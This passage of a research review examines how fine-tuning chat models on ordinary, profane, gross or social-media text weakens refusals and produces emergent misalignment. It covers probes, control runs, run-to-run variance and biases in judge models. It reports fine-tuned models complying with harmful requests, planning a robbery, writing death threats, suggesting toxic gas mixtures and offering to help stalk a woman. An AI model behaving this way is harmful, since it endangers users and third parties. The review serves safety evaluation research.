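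Nearly all of these figures come from automatic judges, which can overestimate the change. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier flagged 5.2% of its Korean answers to harmful requests before training and 17.9% afterwards, with no detectable change in English. Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. All three found an increase, but it was only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. After training, the classifier also flagged 5.5 percentage points more of the Korean answers to harmless prompts, so it was probably reacting partly to a change in the model's style.

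Cao and colleagues did not have people read the responses, but their largest effects would remain after a correction of this size. Even at 40% of its measured value, the smallest rise for Llama 3.1 8B after general instructions would be 13 points. The problem could be worse for a model trained on forum posts, since a judge model might mistake swearing for harmful content.

### Willingness and knowledge

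Ten examples are far too few to teach a model how to write malware. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (2024), a policy brief by Henderson, Qi and colleagues, notes that the models in their 2023 experiments also helped with harmful tasks that the training examples had not covered. The brief concludes that fine-tuning removed the guardrails and revealed behaviour that was already there.

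In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI separated willingness to answer from knowledge more directly. They studied gpt-oss shortly before the company released its weights. The release version scored 0.0 on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure its knowledge of biology. The researchers also made a helpful-only model from it by training it to answer every request. This model refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

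Making the model better at biology took separate training on specialist material, some of which a novice probably could not have put together. Even after this training, the model did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

A model can also lack dangerous knowledge to begin with. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data of several models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well on everything else. They also resisted relearning the filtered material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text. Removing such a model's refusals would expose little dangerous knowledge, although the model could still use dangerous information that a user pasted into the prompt.

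If a model learns so little from 300 million tokens of text on the subject, it is unlikely to learn how to make a pathogen from years of insults and conspiracy theories on a message board. A forum where people trade working malware could teach it more, and de Kock and colleagues' classifiers did learn extremist slang from forum posts. But the main danger from most forum talk is that it might make a model willing to use what it learned in pretraining. That willingness is nearly all that matters for some harms, such as threatening letters, which any competent chat model can write once it stops refusing.

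### What the model still recognises

A model might refuse less because it can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still can but acts on the distinction less. The refusal rate would fall in both cases, so it cannot show which one occurred. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as a possible cause but did not test it.

Cao and colleagues used probes to find out. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. It computes

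score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one position in the text, and w and b are numbers that the researchers fit on labelled examples so that harmful requests score high and harmless ones low. If a probe works on requests it has not seen, the activations contain information that separates the two kinds.

The probes were fitted on each original chat model and then applied, unchanged, to its fine-tuned versions. They could therefore succeed only if the information was still in the same place, whereas probes refitted after fine-tuning could also succeed if it had moved.

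The position matters because a model's activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Chat software adds a template, which includes a few fixed tokens after the request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. The model has processed the whole request by the request's last token, but it doesn't begin its answer until after the last token of the template.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model's activations encode harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's request and refusal mainly at the end of the chat template that follows it. In one experiment, described in their blog post, they took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. The model normally answered "No". Pushing its activations in the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly",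 while pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A model can therefore become more inclined to refuse a request without representing it as more harmful.

Cao and colleagues measured how far apart a probe's scores for the two kinds of request were:

d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) ÷ standard deviation of the scores within each kind

They divided the value after fine-tuning by the value before it. A result of 1 means the probe separates the two kinds as well as it did originally. The table gives one median for versions whose harmful compliance rose by at least 10 points and another for the rest.

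| Fine-tuned versions | End of request | End of template |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals weakened (84) | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Refusals kept (54) | 1.01 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions. It scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.8% of the time, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones stayed where they were. The gap between the mean scores shrank to about 0.53 of its original size, and the scores became about 1.3 times as spread out. Together, these changes give a ratio of about 0.41 (0.53 ÷ 1.3), close to the measured median of 0.38.

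On a scale where the original Llama 3.1 8B puts the average harmless request at 0 and the average harmful one at 1, a request for instructions on robbing a bank scored 1.02 at the end of the template before further training. After training on mathematics problems it scored 1.01, and the model still refused. After training on Alpaca it scored 0.52, and the model began to plan the robbery. Across the versions with weakened refusals, the harmful requests that a model carried out had a median score of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, the ones it carried out still scored 0.95.

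These models seem to still recognise harmful requests but act on that recognition less, and other evidence supports this interpretation. *DataShield* (2026) describes an independent test in which harmful and harmless requests also stayed clearly separable after harmless fine-tuning, while the model became more likely to comply. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the directions for harm and refusal in gpt-oss have a cosine of only 0.16, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

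The probe results have limits. Fine-tuning disturbs the end of the template in general. A probe for an irrelevant property, request length, also got worse there, falling to 0.58 in versions with weakened refusals and 0.72 in the others. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from other sources, the separation at the end of the request fell to 0.84 in versions with weakened refusals, still well above the 0.46 at the end of the template. Most importantly, a probe can detect information that the model does not use. The drift appeared early in training, before most of the rise in harmful compliance. This timing is consistent with the drift causing the loss of refusals but does not prove it.

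### Whether dark text should work the same way

Cao and colleagues used only harmless data, so their result does not automatically extend to fringe or offensive text. The best evidence that it does comes from Zhao and colleagues, who also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests. That kind of training contradicts safety training more directly than forum talk does, yet it barely changed the models' internal judgement of harm. In pretraining experiments by Li and colleagues, models' ability to detect toxic text also improved steadily as the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose. Those were small base models, though, and recognising an insult is different from recognising a dangerous request. Still, fine-tuning on hateful posts seems unlikely to make a chat model lose its ability to recognise harm.

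It is harder to predict whether dark text would weaken refusals as much as Alpaca does. Raw posts contain no chat template, so training on them doesn't directly train the first token of a reply, which is where the change appeared. They might therefore weaken refusals less than the same posts arranged as questions and answers. The content of the replies also matters. Alpaca's replies start by helping, but forum replies often start by jeering, and a model trained to jeer at everyone might dismiss harmful requests along with the rest. Only experiments can settle this, and those on social media posts in the next section come closer to doing so.

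### Borderline answers

A model trained on forum posts may give answers that are hard to classify. Suppose a user asks for a note to frighten a former flatmate, and the model replies, "Write your own threats, you coward." This is a rude refusal. Some researchers, including Zhao and colleagues, count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry". This method works for polite models but would miss this reply, so a forum-trained model could appear to refuse less often when it had only changed how it words its refusals.

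Answers that comply with a harmful request can differ in how harmful they are. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) compares two fine-tuned models' answers to the same request for hate speech. The automatic judge counted both as compliance, although one was essentially harmless and the other highly toxic. The harmful compliance rate measures how often a model complies with harmful requests, but not how much harm its answers could do.

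A model too damaged to produce a sensible answer has neither refused nor complied. Cao and colleagues labelled such answers separately, and used another label for lectures and safe alternatives. Qi and colleagues found that more passes through Alpaca did not necessarily make a model more harmful, probably because overtraining also made it worse at answering harmful requests. In English, Tiny Aya's refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.3 points, but the share of answers flagged as harmful did not detectably change. Someone worried about misuse could reasonably say that this model had lost little safety.

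Models that reason before answering are also harder to compare before and after fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues found that a small version of DeepSeek-R1 almost stopped reasoning after fine-tuning on general instructions. They left it out of the main comparison because its answers were no longer the same kind of text as before.

A high refusal rate can mislead too. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software library for testing and repairing fine-tuned models, warns that its average refusal rate does not distinguish appropriate refusals from indiscriminate ones. It therefore reports separately how often a model refuses harmless requests that merely sound alarming. A forum-trained model that rudely dismissed every user would have a perfect refusal rate but be useless.

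## Separating the effect of the text from the effect of further training

A chat model that refuses less after training on forum posts might also have refused less after training on recipes. Researchers can check this with a control run on ordinary text. Any change in a safety score then splits into two parts:

effect of further training = score after control run − score before

effect of the text = score after dark text − score after control run

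Suppose a model carries out 2% of harmful requests at first, 30% after training on recipes, and 35% after training on forum posts instead. Of the 33-point rise in the forum version, 28 points came from further training itself and 5 from the posts. Someone who tested only the original and the forum version would probably attribute the whole rise to the posts.

### What has to match

The two effects always add up to the total change, but they mean little unless the text is the only difference between the runs. The training method alone can make a large difference. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca. Before training, a judge model rated 6.2% of its answers to harmful requests as unsafe. Full training raised this to 75.4%, while LoRA lowered it to 2.4%. A researcher who used full training for the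 dark text and LoRA for the control could find an "effect of the text" of 73 points even if both runs used the same text. With 5,000 examples, the rates were 71.2% for full training and 44.8% for LoRA, so the amount of text has to match as well.

The result also depends on which ordinary text is used for comparison. In the runs by Cao and colleagues, training on Alpaca weakened refusals and training on mathematics problems mostly did not, so the same forum posts could look harmless compared with Alpaca but dangerous compared with mathematics. Two samples from the same dataset can also differ. When Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful training data, the unsafe share rose to only 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

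### Popular tweets and "brain rot"

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (2025, revised 2026), Xing, Hong and colleagues used control runs to study the effects of training on social media posts. They continued pretraining four small chat models on tweets, with about 1.2 million tokens per run, and defined junk tweets in two ways.

Under the engagement-based definition, junk tweets had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control tweets had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. For the definition based on semantic quality, GPT-4o-mini sorted the tweets, counting clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays as junk and thoughtful or informative tweets as control text. Its labels agreed with those of three human annotators 76% of the time.

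Every model then went through the same instruction tuning on 5,000 Alpaca examples, as did the original models used as the "before" in the comparison. The "before" scores therefore already include any effect of the Alpaca tuning on refusals, which could be large, judging by Guo and colleagues' results.

Xing and colleagues measured safety using harmful instructions from AdvBench and people's attempts, taken from HH-RLHF, to provoke a model into harmful answers. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and they rescaled the average to a risk score out of 100. A model that gives more detailed harmful answers gets a higher score even if it refuses just as often, so the score is not a harmful compliance rate.

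The results for Llama 3 8B were as follows.

| Test | Definition of junk | Before | Control | Junk | Effect of further training | Effect of junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Engagement | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 | +6.6 | +20.8 |
| AdvBench | Semantic quality | 61.4 | 83.8 | 84.4 | +22.4 | +0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | Engagement | 57.2 | 63.4 | 70.8 | +6.2 | +7.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Semantic quality | 57.2 | 61.8 | 70.2 | +4.6 | +8.4 |

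When compared with control runs, the popular short tweets account for three quarters of their 27.4-point rise on AdvBench, while the low-quality tweets account for almost none of their 23.0-point rise. Without the controls, both kinds of junk would seem about equally harmful.

Clickbait may still be harmful. On HH-RLHF, junk accounts for more than half of the rise under both definitions. On AdvBench, the score was already 83.8 after the high-quality tweets, which left little room for junk to raise it.

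Xing and colleagues also mixed junk and control tweets in different proportions. If junk causes the damage, a larger share of it should generally cause more. Reasoning scores fit this pattern, with accuracy on a set of hard science questions falling steadily from 72.1% with no engagement-based junk to 57.2% with only engagement-based junk. Safety scores followed the pattern less consistently.

| Share of junk | AdvBench, engagement | AdvBench, quality | HH-RLHF, engagement | HH-RLHF, quality |
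|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.0 | 83.8 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| 20% | 68.6 | 85.4 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| 50% | 89.0 | 89.6 | 68.0 | 65.8 |
| 80% | 90.6 | 89.8 | 70.6 | 68.8 |
| 100% | 88.8 | 84.4 | 70.8 | 70.2 |

For engagement-based junk, nearly all of the rise on AdvBench came between 20% and 50%. That might be a real threshold, or one of the runs might have turned out unusually safe or unsafe.

The other three models give some support to the finding about engagement, though the sizes vary widely.

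| Model | AdvBench: further training | AdvBench: junk | HH-RLHF: further training | HH-RLHF: junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | +6.6 | +20.8 | +6.2 | +7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +5.4 | +1.2 | −2.2 | +10.8 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +4.2 | +16.8 | +2.8 | +4.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | +15.8 | +7.4 | +10.8 | +2.8 |

Junk raised the risk score of every model on both tests, by an average of 11.6 points on AdvBench and 6.3 on HH-RLHF. But there were only four models, and if junk made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall, all four would still rise on a given test one time in sixteen. When the junk was low-quality tweets, the average effects were only 1.0 and 3.5 points, and Qwen3 4B was safer after junk than after the control on both tests.

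Xing and colleagues also trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on popular short tweets, and its accuracy on the hard science questions fell by 5 points. They report no control result for that model, so the drop could come entirely from further training.

### How the control text changes the result

The control tweets in the engagement experiment had more than 100 tokens, as did only 1.3% of the tweets in the collection, so the experiment compared two extremes instead of comparing junk with a neutral baseline. Xing and colleagues later trained two more Llama 3 8B controls, one on web pages from C4 and the other on randomly chosen tweets. The junk-trained model's AdvBench score was 88.8 in every comparison.

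| Control text | AdvBench after control run | Effect of junk |
|---|---|---|
| Long tweets with no engagement | 68.0 | +20.8 |
| C4 web pages | 75.2 | +13.6 |
| Random tweets | 83.1 | +5.7 |

All three differences are correct, but they apply to different choices. The 5.7 is relevant to a company choosing between a feed of viral tweets and an ordinary sample, and the 13.6 to one choosing between viral tweets and web pages. Random tweets are a demanding control because about half of them are also short. In a separate comparison, the paper gives a different AdvBench score for the long-tweet control, 77.6, which would reduce the effect from 20.8 to 11.2. The two scores may come from different runs.

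That separate comparison tested length and popularity one at a time. Short tweets raised AdvBench risk by 28.6 points compared with long ones, while popular tweets raised it by only 6.4 compared with unpopular ones. Most of the safety effect therefore seems to come from short length, which is unrelated to offensive content. Message board posts are often short too, so an experiment on them needs control posts of similar length. Otherwise, researchers might blame insults for damage that any short text would cause.

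Popular tweets are not hate speech. On a scale from 0 to 1, an automatic classifier gave the popular short tweets an average toxicity of 0.052 and their controls 0.031. The difference is real but small, and both averages are very low. The experiment shows that social media text can weaken safety without being especially toxic, but it is poor evidence about the effect of training on text from a hateful forum.

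### The psychopathy score

Xing and colleagues also gave the models TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality test adapted from questionnaires for people. Llama 3 8B's psychopathy score was 2.2 before training, 39.7 after the control run on long tweets and 75.7 after training on popular short ones. The score rose 37.5 points in the control run, about half as much as it rose with the popular short tweets.

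The other models showed nothing similar. Their psychopathy scores after the control and junk runs were 0.3 and 1.1 for Qwen2.5 7B, 4.4 and 12.2 for Qwen2.5 0.5B, and 0.8 and 2.1 for Qwen3 4B. Even in Llama 3 8B, the effect of low-quality tweets was erratic. The score was 25.8 with no junk and 46.1 with only junk, but 9.3 with 80% junk.

Questionnaires work for people because researchers have checked that the answers correlate with how people behave elsewhere. That link needs checking again for language models. Whether a model picks the callous option in a test might not match how considerately it treats a user who has lost a job. Changes in how a model handles multiple-choice questions can also affect its score. Qwen3 4B, which normally reasons before answering, had a psychopathy score of 21.5 before training and 0.8 after the control run on long, unpopular tweets. Training on those tweets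 seems unlikely to have improved its character that much, so the drop may reflect a change in how it handles the questions.

Xing and colleagues point out that the popular tweets contained more anger, negative sentiment and talk about oneself than the controls. They treat these features only as possible explanations for the rise in Llama's score. The score is good evidence that training changed Llama's answers, but only tests of its behaviour could show that it had become more callous.

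### How much identical runs differ

A control run can also mislead by chance. Fraser and colleagues measured how much safety scores vary when nothing important changes. They fine-tuned 150 versions of two small open models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, using Alpaca, Dolly and some answers that the Llama model had written. They then tested the versions on the 440 harmful requests in SORRY-Bench.

Repeated tests of a single model gave different scores because a model normally picks its words partly at random. One fine-tuned Llama refused to write abuse about Asian students and scolded the user, then wrote the abuse when asked again. The scores of fine-tuned models generally varied more than those of the original models.

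Training results also vary with the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. In the most extreme case, Llama versions that differed only in their seed complied with between 73% and 82% of harmful requests. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions. If Fraser and colleagues used those, some of the rise in harmful compliance may reflect a base model learning to answer questions, though the variation between seeds would be a problem with either version.

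A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Five runs that span 9 points suggest a standard deviation of about 4 points. For the difference between two averages, each taken over n runs, the standard error is

s × √(2/n)

where s is the standard deviation between runs. With one run of each text, this is about 5.5 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be luck. With five runs of each, it falls to 2.5.

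Xing and colleagues report a single score for each condition, on a different scale. If their runs vary by roughly as much, chance probably doesn't explain the 20.8-point effect, but it could easily explain the effects of 0.6, 1.2 and 5.7 points.

Researchers often quote an error bar based only on the number of test questions. For 440 requests and a score near 78%, the standard error is about 2 points, half the variation between runs in the extreme case. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns a different task, also found that variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar. It treats repeated runs with new seeds as a separate control, since they show how much scores change when only the seed changes.

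### Training a model on its own answers

As a control, Fraser and colleagues also had Llama answer the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It complied with harmful requests much less often than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, the rate of harmful compliance fell below its starting level after one pass through the data, then rose slightly above it.

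This suggests that training by itself does little damage, and that most of the damage comes from text the model would not have written. The "effect of further training" that a control run measures is therefore largely an effect of ordinary but unfamiliar text.

Offensive text could therefore damage safety behaviour more than the control text does only because it is less familiar to a polite chat model. To separate offensiveness from unfamiliarity, researchers could add a control with harmless text that the model assigns equally low probability, perhaps text in an obscure dialect or specialist jargon. They could match the texts by comparing the model's loss on each before training.

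### Fewer harmful answers, but worse ones

When models complied with hate speech requests, Fraser and colleagues scored the answers with Perspective API, a Google tool that estimates how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. After training on Dolly, Mistral's answers became more toxic on average, and its most toxic answers became much more so. Llama complied with more of the requests after training, but the average toxicity of its answers barely changed.

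By contrast, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini carried out fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning through the company's interface, probably because of safeguards that OpenAI applies to models fine-tuned this way. But some of the answers it did give were more toxic. One threatened to kill someone for voting, and Fraser and colleagues saw nothing like that from the original model.

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 hateful requests, and its answers have an average toxicity of 0.2. After fine-tuning, it answers 20, with an average of 0.4. Its compliance rate has halved, but the total toxicity is the same. Researchers need to report both figures, along with the worst answers, because a single death threat can barely change an average.

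### Designing a fair comparison

A fair test of forum posts would start with one chat model and train some copies on the posts and others on control text. Fraser and colleagues recommend changing one thing at a time, so the copies should be trained on the same number of tokens, in the same format, with the same method. Matching the number of passes through each dataset isn't enough if the datasets differ in size, because the copies trained on the larger one get more training.

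The most useful control would probably be inoffensive posts of similar length from the same board. To decide whether to use the board at all, researchers could use ordinary web text as the control instead. If every fine-tuned copy goes through instruction tuning afterwards, they should test the original model with and without that step.

Each version should answer the same requests several times, at settings that real users can choose. Fraser and colleagues found that Llama's average harmful compliance was higher when word selection was more random, while Mistral's did not clearly change. People should also check a sample of the judge model's labels for every version, because rude wording may affect its verdicts.

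Smaller effects take more training runs to detect. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, researchers need about ten runs on each text for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect. Two or three runs on each would usually be enough to detect a 20-point effect.

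## Offensive language and harmful conduct

Rudeness and harmfulness are separate properties of an answer. Suppose a user asks what to do about bread stuck in a toaster.

| | Harmless advice | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | "Unplug it, let it cool, then shake the bread out over the bin." | "Happy to help! Leave it plugged in and loosen the bread with a metal fork." |
| Rude | "Unplug the bloody thing, genius, then shake it out over the bin." | "Stop whining, leave it plugged in and stab it with a fork." |

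A single overall safety score can't show whether training on offensive text made a model's language more offensive or its advice more harmful.

The distinction between offensive language and harmful conduct works best for swearing, gross subjects and bad manners, which many adults would tolerate from someone who was good at their job. It doesn't hold for hate speech and threats, where the words themselves cause harm.

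### Toxicity after training on ordinary text and Reddit posts

Fine-tuning can make a chat model more toxic even when the training text contains nothing toxic. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) tested six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on 2,400 prompts, including 1,000 they had picked for severe toxicity. They used a classifier to count the outputs that abused people for characteristics such as race or religion. They then fine-tuned each model on Dolly, the collection of everyday instructions, and repeated the test. The table gives the share of toxic outputs, and includes the base models where the developer had released them.

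| Model | Base model | Chat model | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | not released | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | not released | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Hawkins and colleagues suggested two possible causes but did not choose between them. If the models were forgetting their developers' training, toxicity should return to the base model's level. If they were learning toxicity from the new data, different models trained on the same data should end up at similar levels. The figures fit the second explanation slightly better. All six models finished between 5.8% and 8.8%, with Gemma 2B more toxic than its base model and Llama 2 much less toxic than its own. However, one dataset is not enough to settle the question.

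The researchers also tested 12 models that others had fine-tuned and published on Hugging Face. An "uncensored" Llama 2 produced toxic output 10.0% of the time, up from 6.3%. But a Gemma 2 model that someone had modified to remove its refusals produced toxic output about as often as before, at 0.8% compared with 0.6%. None of the 12 had published safety test results, although people had downloaded the models in the study more than 60,000 times in the previous month.

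*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) fine-tuned a model on Reddit threads and asked it to write replies challenging 128 toxic messages. The original model produced no toxic replies, but 3.1% to 13.3% of the fine-tuned model's replies were toxic, depending on the version. Many of its replies also made no attempt at moderation.

The researchers attribute the toxicity to the Reddit text. Some versions were also given past comments by the user they were answering, but a statistical analysis indicated that these comments were not the cause. However, the baseline was an untuned model, so fine-tuning itself may have contributed. In the 2024 study, fine-tuning on Dolly alone raised Gemma 2B's toxicity by 7.7 points, though on a different test. Most of the text in Reddit threads is not hate speech, so a deliberately hateful collection might raise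 toxicity more.

### Accurate answers with swearing

Testing whether offensive language alone leads to harmful conduct requires training text that is offensive only in its wording. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, describes an attempt to do this. The author collected encyclopedia-style answers on random topics and had a language model rewrite them with frequent swearing but the same facts. Two models then checked the results and removed answers that insulted the reader, demeaned a group or added speculation, which left about 2,000.

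The author fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the profane answers and another on the original, polite ones, then asked both models the open-ended questions from the first study of emergent misalignment. These include what the model would do as ruler of the world and what it would wish for.

The profane model became crude and less coherent, and some of its answers were selfish by the standards of a commercial chat model. It wished for a body to experience the world, or for conversations about *Breaking Bad* instead of users' usual questions. It said that if it ruled the world, it would introduce a global minimum wage and extreme redistribution of wealth. Many people would oppose these policies, but they are hardly malicious.

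The author read the 75 answers that a judge model had rated worst. Ten (13%) were clearly malicious, two were selfish without malice, and the other 63 were neither. The model trained on polite answers gave no malicious ones. Since the 75 were the worst-rated, the share of malicious answers among all the model's answers is presumably much lower than 13%.

Swearing seems to have made the model behave a little worse. The author found that even its harmful answers sounded like an unpleasant person rather than the cartoonish villain that models trained on insecure code sometimes resemble. In one answer, the model said it wanted the user's help tracking down a woman who had left, including finding out where she was living. The author took this as support for the idea in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning can bring out a different character, in this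 case someone who swears a lot.

The experiment was small and informal, with one 8-billion-parameter model and apparently one training run for each kind of text. The author rated the answers, and family members checked ten of the ratings. Nobody could have rated them blind, because the swearing revealed which model had written each answer. The control data also included the polite versions of answers that the checkers had rejected, though this probably made little difference.

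Ordinary chat models also gave some misaligned answers when simply told to swear, so part of the effect may come from the swear words themselves. Once an answer opens with a swear word, a language model tends to continue with the sort of text that usually follows one. The author proposed testing this by having the original model continue the profane model's answers from the first swear word. If its continuations were equally bad, the fine-tuning would mainly have taught the model to start swearing.

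### Judge models and bad language

The experiment's first judge model gave low marks to answers that were profane but, in the author's view, harmless. It gave 10 out of 100 for alignment with human values to one enthusiastic description of the Svalbard seed vault, written for a user who said they were bored.

The author switched to a different judge and told it to ignore tone and rate only the substance. A check on 500 of the training answers, some polite and some profane, suggested that this reduced the bias without removing it. Answers that were acceptable apart from their swearing scored better than before, but the judge still marked down a generally gruff or sassy manner. It gave 0, the score for a totally misaligned answer, to a foul-mouthed reply that asked a bored user what exactly was boring them. It also gave 0 to an answer that wished for the complete FBI file on the Doors.

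Even a moderate bias of this kind can swamp a real effect. Suppose a polite model and a rude model both give harmful answers 2% of the time, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of the rude model's harmless answers. The rude model's measured rate is then

2% + (10% × 98%) = 11.8%

which makes it look about six times as harmful as the polite one.

Other studies have found similar weaknesses in LLM judges. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes a "tone bias", in which a judge treats polite wording as a sign of quality. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that style can affect how consistent a judge's verdicts are, and that different judges often disagree about the same text. Judges were fairly reliable at spotting overt harm such as violence but unreliable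 on bad advice in fields such as finance. Together, these weaknesses might lead a judge to condemn the rude answer that says to unplug the toaster and miss the danger in polite but bad financial advice.

The wording of the judge's instructions may make this worse. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that many studies of emergent misalignment begin by telling the judge, "I am worried it might be harmful". The profanity experiment kept that sentence in its revised instructions.

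One remedy is to ask about specific behaviours instead of overall alignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark that scores abusive content, dangerous content, deception and five other behaviours separately. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured each change as

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

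A model whose rate of abusive answers rises from 10% to 55% has a shift of 0.5, because it has moved halfway from its starting rate to 100%. Qwen3 32B had an average shift of 0.19 for abusive content and 0.09 for dangerous content across the 13 datasets, while Ministral 3 14B averaged 0.64 for both. The usual single score does not show such differences. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

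This benchmark would still not detect everyday rudeness. Its test for abusive content consists mostly of requests to write insults or agree with hateful statements, so a model that swore while answering a harmless question might pass. A study of forum text would need a separate measure of how the model speaks to people who haven't asked for anything offensive.

### Gross but harmless answers

In a second informal experiment, Jonathan Bostock used an offensive subject instead of offensive words. He completed the original work in an afternoon and describes it in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025). The training data were 200 everyday questions with correct answers that mentioned excrement. For example, one question asked what someone might find on a pavement, and the assistant replied "Dog poo". A separate copy of the model that wrote the answers checked them and found nothing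 harmful.

Bostock fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on this data and asked it the standard eight questions 200 times each. Harmful answers were rare, but the fine-tuned model gave them much more often than the original. Its answers included a wish for a guide to hacking a government database and a suggestion to mix household cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas. The worst answers went beyond talk about excrement, so the judge model marking crude language as harmful cannot fully explain the result.

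The first version of the post had no control run. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, commented that even harmless fine-tuning can produce 1–2% misaligned answers on these tests. Bostock then trained another copy on the same questions with ordinary answers, and it gave fewer harmful responses than the copy trained on gross answers.

Bostock pointed out a weakness in that control. At the start of training, the average loss was about 6 nats on the gross answers and 3 on the ordinary ones. If these are averages per token, the model typically gave each token of a gross answer a probability of about 1 in 400, compared with 1 in 20 for an ordinary answer. Both losses ended at around 1 nat, so training on the gross answers had changed the model more. The size of that change, rather than the subject of the answers, could have caused the harm.

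Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They counted 47 misaligned answers among 1,039 coherent ones, or 4.5%. For the same answers, the figure ranged from 3.2% to 7.2% depending on the judge model and the treatment of borderline scores. The effect therefore appears in a second model, though its size is uncertain. They did not train a version of the model on ordinary answers to the same questions.

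### Offensiveness or oddness

Readers of Bostock's post disagreed about why training on harmless answers had this effect. One explanation is that the answers' offensive subject contributed. A language model learns from its pretraining text that filth, insults and cruelty often go together, so training it to produce one may make the others more likely. One commenter suggested that fine-tuning on one "bad" thing may turn the whole set of bad things into wanted outputs.

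Another explanation is that the answers were simply strange. Safety training may work well only for text similar to what a chat model normally produces, and fine-tuning the model on any other kind of text could weaken it. If so, clean but bizarre answers should do as much damage as gross ones.

The table below covers several small experiments. The first four rows come from Bostock and from a follow-up that used the same procedure, *will non dual crap cause emergent misalignment*. The follow-up rewrote the gross answers in the language of meditative traditions that deny any separation between the self and the world, as in "Forest droppings and forest-seer are one nature expressing itself." The last row comes from Gupta and colleagues, who trained Llama on 5,000 statements of unpopular taste in art, music and colours.

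| Training answers | Offensive subject | Starting loss | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | About 3 nats | Fewest in Bostock's comparison of fine-tuned models |
| Gross, in plain language | Yes | About 6 nats | Rare, but more than after ordinary answers |
| Gross, in mystical language | Yes | About 7 nats | Fewer than after plain gross answers |
| Mystical, nothing gross | No | Not reported | None scored above 15 out of 100 for harm |
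| Unpopular tastes | No | Not reported | 5.9% (54 of 918) |

The examples of unpopular taste are the best evidence that odd training data can lead to misaligned answers, because they contain nothing offensive. The model trained on them gave misaligned answers about as often as the model trained on gross answers (5.9% and 4.5%, a difference that chance could explain). The comparison is uneven because there were 25 times as many examples of unpopular taste.

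The mystical answers were at least as unlikely as the plain gross ones, but training on them led to fewer harmful answers. This is evidence that oddness alone does not explain the harmful answers. A commenter objected that the model had probably just learned the mystical style, a much bigger change than learning to mention excrement. This seems right, since the fine-tuned model answered the question about wishes by explaining that all wishes come from a sense of lack. Still, the result suggests that the content of strange text matters, and that some strange text makes a model more placid.

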